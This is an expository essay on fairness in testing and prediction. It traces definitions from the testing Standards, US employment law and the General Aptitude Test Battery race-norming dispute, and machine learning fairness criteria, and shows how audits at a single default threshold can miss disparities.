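Davidson finds three main requirements for a fair test in the 2014 edition. It should measure the same thing in everyone who takes it, its scores should mean the same thing for everyone, and irrelevant personal characteristics should neither help nor hinder anyone. None of these involves a cutoff, so a college cannot violate them by choosing a bad one. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a standard reference work, summarizes the same edition more broadly. Its summary also includes the validity of interpreting and using individual scores, so a harmful cutoff could count as unfair.

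A use may be open to objection even when the scores are accurate. The Center for Assessment's *Fairness in Educational Testing* considers a test that correctly identifies which students are ready for college. The test and its purpose may both be fair, but colleges that use it for admissions may deny people with low scores the advantages of a degree. Cizek would treat this as a question of justification, and McNamara and Ryan as one of justice. Camilli and Newton, in *Doing Justice to Fairness*, say that fairness still has no generally agreed place within validity, and that its relationship to justice extends well beyond the *Standards*.

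The three associations are now revising the 2014 edition. They named the committee in June 2024, in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). Respondents in *Results of NCME Survey on Revisions to the 2014 Standards* wanted the new edition to address fairness throughout and to cover artificial intelligence and machine learning. The programme for NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) included an April 10 session on the foundations chapters. AERA planned another session that spring, on the chapters about developing, administering and scoring tests, to present major proposed changes and ask members for their reactions. The committee was therefore still consulting in spring 2026, and the 2014 definition of validity was still in force.

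## US employment law and the General Aptitude Test Battery

American courts had to decide whether particular employers had broken the law while psychometricians were still revising their definitions of fairness. Section 703(h) of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows an employer to give a professionally developed ability test and act on the results, provided that "such test, its administration or action upon the results" is not "designed, intended or used to discriminate" by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A court can therefore examine the test, its administration and the use of its results separately. An employer might discriminate by choosing questions that keep a group out, giving one group less time to answer a sound set of questions, or setting one group a higher pass mark.

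The wording of Title VII leaves it unclear whether an employer who doesn't intend to discriminate still "uses" a test to do so if few members of one group pass. The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*, a chapter of a 1989 report on employment testing, quotes a memorandum in which two senators assured employers that they could set qualifications as high as they liked. But in 1966 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency Congress had created to promote compliance with the law, decided that discrimination includes any employment practice with an "adverse impact" on a protected group.

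### Griggs and the four-fifths comparison

The Supreme Court took the EEOC's side in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had kept black workers in its lowest-paid department. On the day Title VII took effect, it began to require new employees to pass two aptitude tests before they could work anywhere else in the plant. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of them would have failed. The company had no evidence that the tests predicted performance in the jobs. The Court held that good intentions were no defense, and that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". It did not find the tests themselves biased, and another employer could lawfully have used them for a job in which they predicted performance.

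In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies generally infer adverse impact if a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. Computing a selection rate requires a cutoff, so this criterion applies to the use of a test rather than to the test itself. If the three colleges in the first section were employers, group B's selection rate would be 88% of group A's at the cutoff of 20, 48% at the cutoff of 60 and 25% at the cutoff of 80. Only the employer with the lowest cutoff would pass. New York City later used the same ratio in its audits of automated hiring tools. According to the National Law Review (2026), the Guidelines' term "selection procedure" is broad enough to cover AI screening in general.

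An employer whose test has an adverse impact must show that it is valid for the job. Here too the Guidelines apply to the test's use, because evidence that justifies a pass mark may not be enough to justify ranking applicants by score. They also include a check closer to a test-level criterion, under which a test may be unfair if one group scores lower without performing correspondingly worse on the job. But an employer whose procedure has no adverse impact does not have to validate it, even if the test does not predict job performance.

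In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that an employer could not defend a test with unequal pass rates by pointing to its final promotion rates. A state agency had used a written examination as the first step in choosing supervisors. The pass rate was 54% for black candidates, well below four fifths of the 80% rate for white candidates. The agency ultimately promoted 23% of all the black candidates and 14% of all the white candidates. The Court reasoned that Title VII protected the individuals whom the pass mark had excluded.

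The Guidelines may not last much longer. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they were unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports the Office's view that employers should be liable only for practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". A gap in selection rates would then matter only as evidence of intent. In July, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the Guidelines from its regulations but kept the requirement that hiring methods be job-related.

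The EEOC is also preparing to withdraw them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency planned to issue a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. On that timetable, the EEOC's text is still in force in early December 2026, although the Justice Department considers it unlawful. Neither agency can change Title VII, and courts do not have to accept the Justice Department's reading of it.

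### One test and three referral rules

State employment offices in the United States refer job seekers to employers with vacancies. For decades the U.S. Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, supplied them with a test for this purpose, the General Aptitude Test Battery. According to Gottfredson's *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), the offices made little use of it because applicants only had to clear several low cutoffs, which wasted most of the information in the scores, and because the Service had validated the battery for just a few hundred of the thousands of jobs the offices handled.

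By 1980 the Service had concluded from new research that the battery could predict performance in nearly every job. It began to extend the battery to more occupations in 1981, and offices that adopted the new system referred applicants in order of score. Ranking by raw score would have put few black or Hispanic applicants near the top. The Service therefore converted each raw score into a percentile among workers in the applicant's own group (black, Hispanic or other), and the offices ranked everyone by percentile. For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became 79 for a black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else.

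This amounts to a different cutoff for each group. In one family of jobs, an office that referred everyone at or above the 70th percentile would have required a raw score of 283 from black applicants and 327 from white ones. The office would have referred very different people under low cutoffs, a single ranking and separate percentiles, even though the questions and raw scores were the same under all three.

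The offices did no hiring, but they had reason to worry about selection rates because the Uniform Guidelines' *Questions & Answers* applies the Guidelines to a placement office that refers some people to an employer and rejects others.

In November 1986 William Bradford Reynolds, the Assistant Attorney General for Civil Rights, wrote to the director of the Service that the practice was illegal. According to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, the Justice Department charged the Service with intentional racial discrimination. Reynolds argued that the government could give racial preferences only as a last resort, to remedy serious discrimination by a specific employer, but the Service gave them whether or not the employer had ever discriminated.

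The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law replied that courts had approved similar adjustments. In one case, a federal appeals court had allowed New York to add 250 points to each minority candidate's score on a promotion examination, because the written part underpredicted how well those candidates did the job. That precedent applies poorly to the battery, which did not underpredict black workers' performance. The Service agreed to stop expanding the system until a committee of the National Research Council had studied it.

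### What the committee found

*Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of the National Academies committee's 1989 report, put the battery's average correlation with supervisors' ratings at 0.30, with most jobs between 0.20 and 0.40. This relationship is modest enough that an applicant at the 16th percentile on the test still has a 38% chance of being an above-average worker. Black applicants scored about 0.9 standard deviations lower than white applicants on average. A single regression line for both groups slightly overpredicted black workers' performance, so by Cleary's definition the battery was not biased against them.

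The committee illustrated the effect of errors with a study of 91 white and 45 black working carpenters, dividing their test scores and supervisors' ratings at arbitrary cutoffs. The last column of the table gives Gottfredson's later estimate of what would happen if the black carpenters' scores were high enough for good workers from both groups to have about the same chance of passing.

| | White | Black | Black, adjusted scores |
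|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers: pass / fail | 60 / 11 | 8 / 8 | 14 / 2 |
| Poor workers: pass / fail | 9 / 11 | 5 / 24 | 17 / 12 |
| Share who pass among good workers | 85% | 50% | 88% |
| Share who pass among poor workers | 45% | 17% | 59% |
| Share of good workers among those who pass | 87% | 62% | 45% |

With unadjusted scores, the test seems to favor black carpenters in one respect, because more of the black carpenters who passed were poor workers. Cole's definition instead compares the good workers, and half of the good black carpenters would have missed a referral, compared with 15% of the good white ones. The committee acknowledged that such errors affect low scorers of every race, but it gave more weight to the second comparison because it thought the test's inadequacies should not fall hardest on groups already burdened by discrimination.

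The carpenters are a small and rather extreme sample. The committee's averages, a correlation of 0.30 and a gap of 0.9 standard deviations, give a more typical case if we assume normal distributions and one regression line for both groups. We count workers as able if they would perform above the majority's average. An office that refers the top 20% of majority applicants, and applies the same cutoff to everyone, will refer 4% of minority applicants. It will refer 27% of able majority applicants but only 7% of able minority applicants. If it refers the top 20% of each group instead, it will refer 29% of able minority applicants, but the share of referred minority applicants who are able will fall from 65% to 56%. Among referred majority applicants, 67% will be able under either rule.

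The committee also considered an adjustment that depends on how well the test predicts performance. Let m be the gap in average scores, in standard deviations, and r the correlation between scores and performance. If one regression line fits both groups, their average performance differs by rm standard deviations. That difference in performance accounts for r × rm, or r²m, of the gap in scores. Workers in the two groups who perform equally well therefore differ in score by (1 − r²)m on average, and the adjustment adds this amount to each minority score. With a gap of one standard deviation, the adjustment is 0.91 if r is 0.3, 0.19 if r is 0.9, and zero if the test predicts perfectly.

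At the battery's level of validity, this rule and the within-group percentiles gave almost the same results. The committee slightly preferred the percentiles because they were easier to apply. It recommended that offices continue to adjust scores for black and Hispanic applicants so that able workers in each group had about the same chance of referral. It judged the loss in expected performance small but warned that the loss would matter more to an employer with 10 or 20 candidates per vacancy.

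To protect white applicants, the committee suggested referring everyone who qualified on either the raw scores or the adjusted ones. In its example, an employer who asked for four candidates would receive six. Nobody would lose a referral, but each candidate would face more competition, and the employer would have to choose among them. The committee also wanted employers to receive each applicant's percentile, labeled with the comparison group, and estimated chance of being an above-average worker. It considered it "deceptive" to give applicants percentiles without explaining the separate norms.

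### Gottfredson's criticism

Gottfredson accuses the committee of presenting a political choice as a scientific one. The committee preferred to calculate the error rate among good workers. She sees no technical reason to prefer that to the error rate among people who pass the test, which employers normally want to know. She adds that the size of the supposed unfairness depends on where the committee puts the cutoffs.

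She also thinks the committee ignored much of the harm. In her version of the carpenters' results, six more good black workers pass, but so do twelve more poor ones. Then fewer than half of the black carpenters who pass are good workers, and an employer who hired everyone who passed would come to associate being black with poor work. Borsboom and colleagues worried about the same kind of prejudice.

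This drawback is real, but the carpenter data make it look larger than it typically is. Supervisors rated 78% of the white carpenters as good but only 36% of the black ones, a much larger difference than we would expect from the battery's average validity. In the more typical case above, 56% of the minority workers referred are able, compared with 67% of the majority workers. Gottfredson also argues that a cutoff that treats good workers equally will, except in improbable circumstances, treat poor workers unequally. That happens with the carpenters, but in the typical case the office would refer nearly equal shares of the less able applicants, 13% from the majority and 14% from the minority.

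Gottfredson's objection to who benefits is harder to answer. The committee wanted to help able people whom the test underrates, some of whom are white. Yet the adjustment raises the scores of all black and Hispanic applicants and no white applicants. Among black and Hispanic applicants, those with the highest scores usually benefit first, because offices refer people from the top down. The committee's concern for groups that have suffered discrimination can justify this, but the error rates alone cannot. Gottfredson would prefer policymakers to put explicit values on each kind of error for each group, as Petersen and Novick had proposed. The committee had conceded that psychometrics alone could not settle what counted as fair use of the battery.

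### The ban on separate cutoffs

Two years after the report, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. According to Gottfredson, EEOC staff had begun to use the committee's reasoning to press large companies to adjust their scores, and the committee's definition of fairness had entered the legislative history of a civil rights bill that the president vetoed in 1990. When this became public, the sponsors of the 1991 bill, who were already denying that it would lead to quotas, agreed to the ban.

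The Department of Labor had proposed suspending the battery for two years while it tried to improve the battery's validity. It later announced that it would keep the battery but drop the within-group scores. Most state employment services still stopped using the battery for referrals, because unadjusted scores exposed them to lawsuits over disparate impact.

The ban also rules out adjustments that correct a biased test. In Cole's case A, minority applicants did better than the common regression line predicted, and the same separate cutoffs met the fairness criteria of Thorndike, Cole, and Einhorn and Bass. Employers may no longer use such cutoffs, and they may no longer add 250 points to make up for underprediction, as New York did.

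An employer can still move the single cutoff, but this helps little when the gap in scores is large. With a gap of 0.9 standard deviations, a test meets the four-fifths comparison only if the cutoff is low enough for about 95% of the majority and 76% of the minority to pass. An employer that wanted to select the top 20% of the majority and still meet the comparison would need a test with a gap of no more than about 0.15 standard deviations.

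Some psychologists proposed *banding*, which treats scores as tied unless they differ by more than measurement error could easily explain. On the Wonderlic, a widely used employment test, a band can be 0.96 standard deviations wide, about as large as the average gap between black and white test takers. But Gottfredson points out that banding removes most of the disparity only if the employer prefers minority applicants within each band.

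The remaining option is to change the test itself. Gottfredson suggests adding measures of some personality traits, which could reduce the gap and improve prediction for some jobs, although she expects little effect in the most intellectually demanding ones. Test makers can also choose questions on which the groups differ less. Illinois had been doing this since 1985 in its licensing tests for insurance agents, after the Golden Rule Insurance Company sued the state and the Educational Testing Service. Under the settlement, the test makers had to prefer questions that at least 40% of test takers answered correctly and on which black and white success rates differed by no more than 15 percentage points.

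The committee that studied the battery rejected this method. The groups differ least on very easy and very hard questions, and the 40% rule excludes the hard ones. Choosing questions this way would also make a test less reliable for people with middling and high scores. In Illinois, an advisory committee followed the results for three years and found that the gap narrowed only modestly.

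## Models and uses in machine learning fairness research

About forty years after Petersen and Novick's article, machine learning researchers arrived at several of the psychometricians' definitions and gave them new names, which Hutchinson and Mitchell matched with the old ones. Cole's definition became *equality of opportunity*, and Linn's became *predictive parity*. Petersen and Novick's first pair of conditions, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, became *equalized odds*, or *separation*. Their second pair, which requires acceptances and rejections to be equally reliable in every group, is a form of *sufficiency*. Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no counterpart to Thorndike's ratio in machine learning.

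They also classed sixteen psychometric criteria by whether each concerns the test or its use, and found eight of each. The definitions of Cole, Linn, and Petersen and Novick, which have exact counterparts in machine learning, all concern use. Cleary's condition and three of Darlington's formulas concern the test, and they match a machine learning criterion only if the variables are normally distributed. Machine learning researchers had therefore mostly reinvented the definitions that need a cutoff, but commonly wrote about fair models and fair predictions.

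The new names make it easy to overlook whether a criterion applies to scores or to decisions. Hutchinson and Mitchell put both Cleary's condition and Petersen and Novick's second pair under sufficiency, although Cleary compared people with the same score, while Petersen and Novick compared people who received the same decision. Separation likewise covers both one of Darlington's formulas for scores and a pair of conditions on decisions. If a researcher reports only that a model satisfies separation, readers cannot tell whether this is true of its scores or only of its decisions at one threshold.

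### Criteria with and without a threshold

In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020), Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah call a criterion "threshold-free" if it applies to predicted probabilities and "threshold-based" if it applies to yes-or-no predictions. The table sorts the main criteria this way. Each cell gives what must be equal between groups.

| Criterion | Without a threshold | With a threshold |
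|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Distribution of scores | Selection rate |
| Equality of opportunity | Distribution of scores among those who would succeed | True positive rate |
| Equalized odds (separation) | Distribution of scores among those who would succeed, and among those who would fail | True positive rate and false positive rate |
| Sufficiency | Success rate at each score | Success rate among those selected, and among those rejected |
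| Calibration within groups | Success rate at each score, which must also equal the score | – |
| Predictive parity | – | Positive predictive value |
| Equal AUC | Chance that someone who would succeed outscores someone who would fail | – |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined equalized odds for both scores and decisions. A score satisfies it if people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores whatever their group, meaning that Pr(R ≥ t | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every group a, for both outcomes y and every threshold t. A decision satisfies it if the same equality holds at the one threshold in use. A score that satisfies equalized odds therefore produces decisions that satisfy it at any threshold.

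Decisions made at one threshold can satisfy equalized odds even when the underlying scores do not. Suppose a lender's model gives only three scores, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and each group contains 100 people who would repay a loan. In group A, 20 of them score 0.4, 60 score 0.6 and 20 score 0.8. In group B, 20 score 0.4, 20 score 0.6 and 60 score 0.8. The people who would default have the same distribution of scores in both groups. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 80% of the people who would repay in each group, so its decisions satisfy equalized odds. The scores do not, because people who would repay are three times as likely to get the top score in group B as in group A. An auditor who looks only at the decisions cannot detect this difference. To conclude that the scores also satisfy equalized odds, she would have to find equal true and false positive rates at every threshold.

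Some biased scores fail equalized odds, but a lender can still use them to make decisions that satisfy it by setting a different threshold for each group. Suppose people in group B score exactly 0.1 lower than people in group A with the same outcome. Any single threshold then gives the groups different error rates, but a threshold 0.1 lower for group B makes the rates equal. Hardt and colleagues say that such a score has "matching" ROC curves. An ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and here both groups have the same combinations of rates at different thresholds.

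Sufficiency, by contrast, can hold for test scores but not for the decisions based on them, as happened when the college in the earlier example expanded to 130 places. Its decisions failed sufficiency because entrants from group A succeeded more often than those from group B. Calibration within groups has the same limitation. Hutchinson and Mitchell think it can count as a property of the model, but it does not guarantee equal rates of any kind at the threshold a lender uses.

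Other measures that need no threshold guarantee even less. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random person who would succeed has a higher score than a random person who would fail. Suppose that in group A everyone who would repay scores 0.9 and everyone who would default scores 0.7, while in group B the scores are 0.6 and 0.3. The model ranks people perfectly within each group, so both groups have an AUC of 100%. Yet a lender with a threshold of 0.65 would approve everyone in group A, including the defaulters, and nobody in group B. Pfohl and colleagues therefore also compare people across groups. For example, they measure how often someone in group B who would repay outscores someone in group A who would default, which never happens with the scores above.

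Equal average scores do not guarantee equal outcomes either. Suppose every good borrower in group A scores 0.6, while half of those in group B score 0.4 and half score 0.8. The averages are equal, but a threshold of 0.5 excludes half of group B's good borrowers and none of group A's.

Only equal distributions give a guarantee at every threshold, but pushing a model toward them can make its predictions worse. Pfohl and colleagues trained clinical models for 25 combinations of database, medical outcome and patient characteristic, and penalized the models for differences between groups in the distribution of predictions. The penalties made predictions within groups worse by several measures in nearly every case, and their effect on calibration varied.

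Researchers often confuse the score and decision forms of fairness criteria. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, quotes several well-known papers that use "prediction" and "decision" interchangeably, including the one by Hardt and colleagues. Beigang's own summary of the criteria credits predictive parity to Cleary, although Cleary's condition is about scores. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, describe calibration as "equal precision", but precision is another name for positive predictive value, which requires a threshold.

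### Separating predictions from decisions

Hutchinson and Mitchell called the question of models and uses "largely implicit or missing". In the best-known papers of the time, it was more implicit than missing. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, points out that an algorithm's estimate is often only an "input" to a larger process, as when a judge or a doctor receives a risk score and then decides what to do.

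Hardt and colleagues separated the two stages in practice by leaving the trained model unchanged and choosing a threshold on its score for each group to satisfy equalized odds. If the score predicts better in one group, one threshold per group may not be enough. Suppose the best a lender can do in group B is to approve 70% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default. In group A, a strict threshold approves 50% and 5% of these people, respectively, and a lenient one approves 90% and 35%. The lender can match group B's rates by applying each threshold to a random half of group A's applicants. A coin toss then effectively decides whether applicants who score between the two thresholds get a loan. Equality of opportunity does not require the coin toss, because only the true positive rates have to match.

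This procedure discards some of the score's accuracy in group A. Hardt and colleagues consider that an advantage, because the lender bears the cost of poor prediction and can reduce it by predicting better for group B. Cole had given much the same reason for making colleges bear the burden of a bad test.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), by Sam Corbett-Davies and four co-authors, proves that among all decision rules that satisfy any of three common fairness criteria, the one with the highest immediate utility applies a threshold to each person's estimated risk. Satisfying the criteria generally requires a different threshold for each race. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits such race-specific thresholds in American employment tests.

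Corbett-Davies later argued against imposing such criteria at all. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) distinguish a risk score s(x) from a decision rule d(x). They argue that the score should estimate risk as accurately as possible, using group membership if that helps. The decision rule should then apply one threshold to everyone, set by the decision's harms and benefits. For a judge who must detain or release defendants before trial, the threshold is the harm of detaining someone divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If the benefit of preventing a crime is five times the harm of a detention, the judge should detain people whose risk is at least 20%.

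Their main example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones, and its developers replied that the positive predictive values were equal for the two groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel observe that both sides were comparing rates that depend on decisions. So the dispute that made algorithmic fairness a public issue was largely about COMPAS at a particular threshold, although people generally took it to be about COMPAS itself.

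The tool also has a bias that one can find without setting a threshold. In Broward County, Florida, less than half of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a seven were about as risky as men with a five. A court can correct this in the model or in its use. Wisconsin uses risk tools that take gender into account, and some judges elsewhere mentally discount women's scores.

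Corbett-Davies and Goel also explain why passing a threshold-free test does not show that a model is fair. Suppose that, among both black and white residents of a neighborhood, half have a 95% chance of repaying a loan and half have a 65% chance. A bank that wants to avoid lending there can build a model that uses only an applicant's address. The model will give everyone in the neighborhood a score of 0.8, and a threshold of 0.85 will exclude them all. The scores are calibrated within groups, since 0.8 is the average repayment rate for both races. But no threshold could separate the good risks from the bad ones, because the bank has left the necessary information out of the model. This is a fault in the model itself, and a calibration test does not detect it.

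All these authors distinguished scores from decisions before Hutchinson and Mitchell published their survey, but they seldom asked directly whether "fair" describes scores or decisions. Two later papers address this question directly and give different answers.

Beigang thinks that predictions and decisions can be unfair in different ways. A prediction is unfair if it is biased, which an investigator can test with equalized odds or calibration within groups. A decision is unfair if it distributes some good in a way that violates the principle of justice for that kind of good. Demographic parity may be the right principle for some goods but not others.

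In one of Beigang's examples, a system predicts a 20% chance of offending for people in one neighborhood and 80% for people in another, and recommends monitoring anyone above 70%. Two of the four white people and two of the four non-white people later offend. Among those who don't, the average prediction is 20% for white people and 50% for non-white people, so the model is biased. Beigang would repair the model but keep the decision rule, assuming that future offenders are the right people to monitor. In another example, a university predicts success equally well for applicants with and without dyslexia, but admits two of the four without it and one of the four with it. If dyslexia should not affect admission rates, the university should keep the model and change the decision rule.

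This division is useful for deciding what to repair, but neither test evaluates the choice of threshold. Beigang judges a decision rule by assuming that the predictions are perfectly accurate. Every prediction would then be 0 or 1, so thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 would select the same people, and a badly chosen threshold would pass. Beigang suggests a separate cutoff for dyslexic applicants, but for the same reason this would not change the test's result unless the cutoff were zero, which would admit them all.

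Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, hold that only the whole decision system can be fair or unfair, because a prediction affects nobody until someone acts on it. They use a bank loan to show how a decision differs from a prediction. Let α be the bank's profit if a borrower repays, β its loss if the borrower defaults, and γ what it would earn by investing the money elsewhere. Lending is worthwhile if the probability of repayment exceeds (β + γ) / (α + β). If α is $100, β is $800 and γ is $10, the threshold is 0.9. If the bank raises its interest rate so that α is $200, and the same people still repay, the threshold falls to 0.81. The bank's model is unchanged, but the new threshold may make its decisions fair where they were unfair before, or the reverse.

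They assign duties to both the decision-maker and the prediction-modeler. The decision-maker must say what outcome to predict and which groups to protect, and must choose the fairness criterion. The prediction-modeler must then supply probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, along with the model's calibration and the distribution of probabilities in each group. The bank needs this information to work out which thresholds would satisfy its chosen criterion. The modeler, like a test company, is therefore responsible for specific information about the model, but does not certify that the model is fair. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) defends the contrary view that predictive models are subject to a standard of justice distinct from the standards for decisions.

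### What researchers report

In two reviews of medical research, most of the work on fairness judged models by criteria that need a threshold. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024) found that 248 of the papers it covered, or 91%, dealt with fairness between groups. The most common group measures were differences in performance, typically in accuracy, true positive rates or false positive rates, which appeared in 184 papers. Only nine papers assessed calibration. *Unmasking Bias in AI* (2023), a smaller review of models built on health records, found twelve studies that used fairness metrics. Nine of them compared error rates and one compared calibration. These counts do not show how many papers reported their threshold or explained why they chose it.

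A cutoff of 0.5 is still a normal choice in recent papers. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) observes that fairness research often concerns yes-or-no predictions, and it uses 0.5 throughout, treating false positives and false negatives as equally bad. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also uses 0.5, but is more explicit that the threshold defines the classifier people will use, and therefore its fairness audit too. An appendix repeats the experiment at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

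That paper applies the same default to the COMPAS data on criminal defendants and to a collection of German credit records. The two errors are unlikely to be equally bad for a court and also equally bad for a bank. The paper recommends basing the threshold on the costs or regulations that apply where the model will be used, or choosing it with validation data if no such policy exists. Researchers who work with old public records will often have no such policy to follow, since no court or bank plans to use their model.

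A default threshold can also distort comparisons between methods. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) compares several techniques for making models fairer. One sets its own thresholds, while the others use the underlying model's default. The one that sets its own seemed to do by far the most damage to the worst-affected group, but much of the apparent damage came from the change of threshold. The typical loss roughly halved under a measure of accuracy that gives each outcome equal weight.

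*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) instead evaluates a model over a range of thresholds. At high thresholds, the difference between groups in false positive rates nearly disappears, while the difference in false negative rates becomes almost as large as it can be. Some researchers now test several thresholds while others still fix one for convenience, but a handful of papers cannot establish how common either practice is.

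Scantamburlo and colleagues suggest why researchers so often overlook the distinction. If they assume that a given prediction always leads to the same decision, they can study the effect of the model by itself. The mathematics makes this assumption seem natural, because a program that sorts cases into categories is choosing among options, so its predictions look like decisions. Beigang adds that decisions nearly always depend closely on predictions, so people may see no need to tell them apart. Scantamburlo and colleagues also point out that the people who build a model often work in a different department or company from those who use it, and don't know enough about its context to make fairness decisions.

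### Models with no single use

A bank's model has one purpose, but people use a general-purpose language model to assess job applicants, draft emails and answer medical questions. Its developer cannot list all the uses in advance. Anthis and colleagues argue that such a model cannot be fair in general by the standards researchers developed for narrower systems.

Anthis and colleagues argue in part that an investigator can check whether a tool for predicting reoffending treats groups equally in one court's jurisdiction, but the text that a language model learns from does not come from any definite population of people. They also cite a 2021 result by Lechner and co-authors that no nontrivial model can be fair for every population to which someone might apply it.

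Another part concerns the information that a fair model should ignore, which depends on its use. A lender may want to exclude gender from its decisions, but someone who asks for help with an email about a conflict at work may need the model to account for gender's role in the conflict, and a doctor may need it to consider pregnancy. A developer who removed every characteristic that might be improper in some context would leave the model with too little information to be useful. Combining fair models also does not guarantee a fair system. Even if two models each satisfy a fairness criterion, a system that feeds one's output into the other may not.

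Researchers have nonetheless worked toward certificates, as the title of *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (2024) indicates. The result about populations rules out a guarantee for all of them, but not every certificate. An employer needs a guarantee only for its own applicants and jobs, much as the makers of the SAT name a target population. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend testing models in particular contexts and want developers to share information about how people actually use them. They concede that they did not derive their claims mathematically, that a new definition of fairness might avoid the difficulties, and that nobody has measured how closely a model could satisfy the existing definitions in practice.

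They see another possibility in the flexibility of language models, which might eventually be able to follow a user's instruction to be fair in the way that suits the task. They warn that a model could also repeat its own blind spots when correcting itself. If the approach worked, fairness would depend partly on the user's instruction, and a different instruction to the same model could produce unfair results.

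Even calibration within groups requires a model to predict an outcome, and a model that drafts emails does not predict one. An employer can get a language model to do so by asking for the probability that each applicant will succeed in a particular job. An auditor who later learned how the applicants did could check whether those probabilities were calibrated for each group. If the employer instead asks only whether to interview each applicant, the model answers yes or no. The auditor can compare the groups' selection rates, but without scores she cannot check calibration or find out how a stricter or more lenient threshold would have changed those rates.

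## What testing at one default threshold leaves out

An auditor with a model's scores can test any threshold, but she may test only the default. Hutchinson and Mitchell observe that developers sometimes train a model to be "fair" at a default threshold such as 0.5, although changing the threshold can greatly affect fairness. Cole's case B shows how large the effect can be, even for a test that satisfies Cleary's condition.

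### Case B at five cutoffs

In case B, an applicant's predicted grade is half her score, whatever her group, and she succeeds if her actual grade is above 0. Actual grades vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87. An applicant who scores 0 has a predicted grade of 0, so her chance of success is 50%. One who scores 1 has a predicted grade of 0.5, which is 0.58 standard deviations above 0, so her chance is 72%. Software that reported these probabilities instead of the scores would be calibrated within both groups, and its default threshold of 0.5 would correspond to a score of 0.

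The table shows what happens if the college applies each of five cutoffs to everyone. Where a cell has two figures, the minority's comes first.

| Score cutoff | −2 | −1 | 0 (default) | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success at the cutoff | 12% | 28% | 50% | 72% | 88% |
| Selection rate | 84% / 98% | 50% / 84% | 16% / 50% | 2.3% / 16% | 0.14% / 2.3% |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
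| True positive rate | 96% / 99.6% | 74% / 94% | 32% / 67% | 6% / 25% | 0.4% / 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 35% / 51% | 45% / 56% | 61% / 67% | 78% / 80% | 90% / 91% |

At the default cutoff of 0, the true positive rates differ by 35 percentage points, almost exactly the largest difference that any cutoff produces. But when the disparity is measured as a ratio, it keeps growing as the cutoff rises above the default. A capable minority applicant is about half as likely to get in as a capable majority applicant at a cutoff of 0, less than a quarter as likely at 1, and a tenth as likely at 2. A college that raised its cutoff from 0 to 1 could truthfully report that it had cut the difference from 35 points to 19, although the relative chances of capable minority applicants had halved.

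The positive predictive values follow yet another pattern, differing by 16 points at the lowest cutoff and hardly at all at the highest. A very selective college would therefore see almost no difference between the groups in how well its entrants do.

### Equal at the default

In case B, an auditor would at least notice a large gap at the default, but with other scores she might find none. Suppose a court flags defendants whose risk scores are at or above a cutoff, set to 0 by default. Among people who would not reoffend, scores are normally distributed with an average of 0 in both groups, but the standard deviation is 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B. At the default, the court wrongly flags half of these people in each group, so the false positive rates are equal and the auditor may well approve the tool.

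If the jail fills up and the court raises the cutoff to 1, then of the people who would not reoffend, it will flag 16% in group A and 25% in group B. At a cutoff of 2, the figures are 2% and 9%. If the court becomes more cautious and lowers the cutoff to −1, they are 84% and 75%. Group B is worse off above the default and group A below it, but the auditor tested only the default. Averaging the differences at −1 and 1 would not reveal this either, because they cancel out.

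### Scarce places

A default threshold does not depend on how many places there are. In case B, a threshold of 0.5 would admit about 16 minority applicants and 200 majority applicants to a college with 100 places. The college has to raise the cutoff to 0.71. At that cutoff an applicant has a 66% chance of success, and the ratio of selection rates falls from 0.32 to less than 0.2. An audit at 0.5 would therefore report the ratio of 0.32, which belongs to an admissions policy the college cannot carry out.

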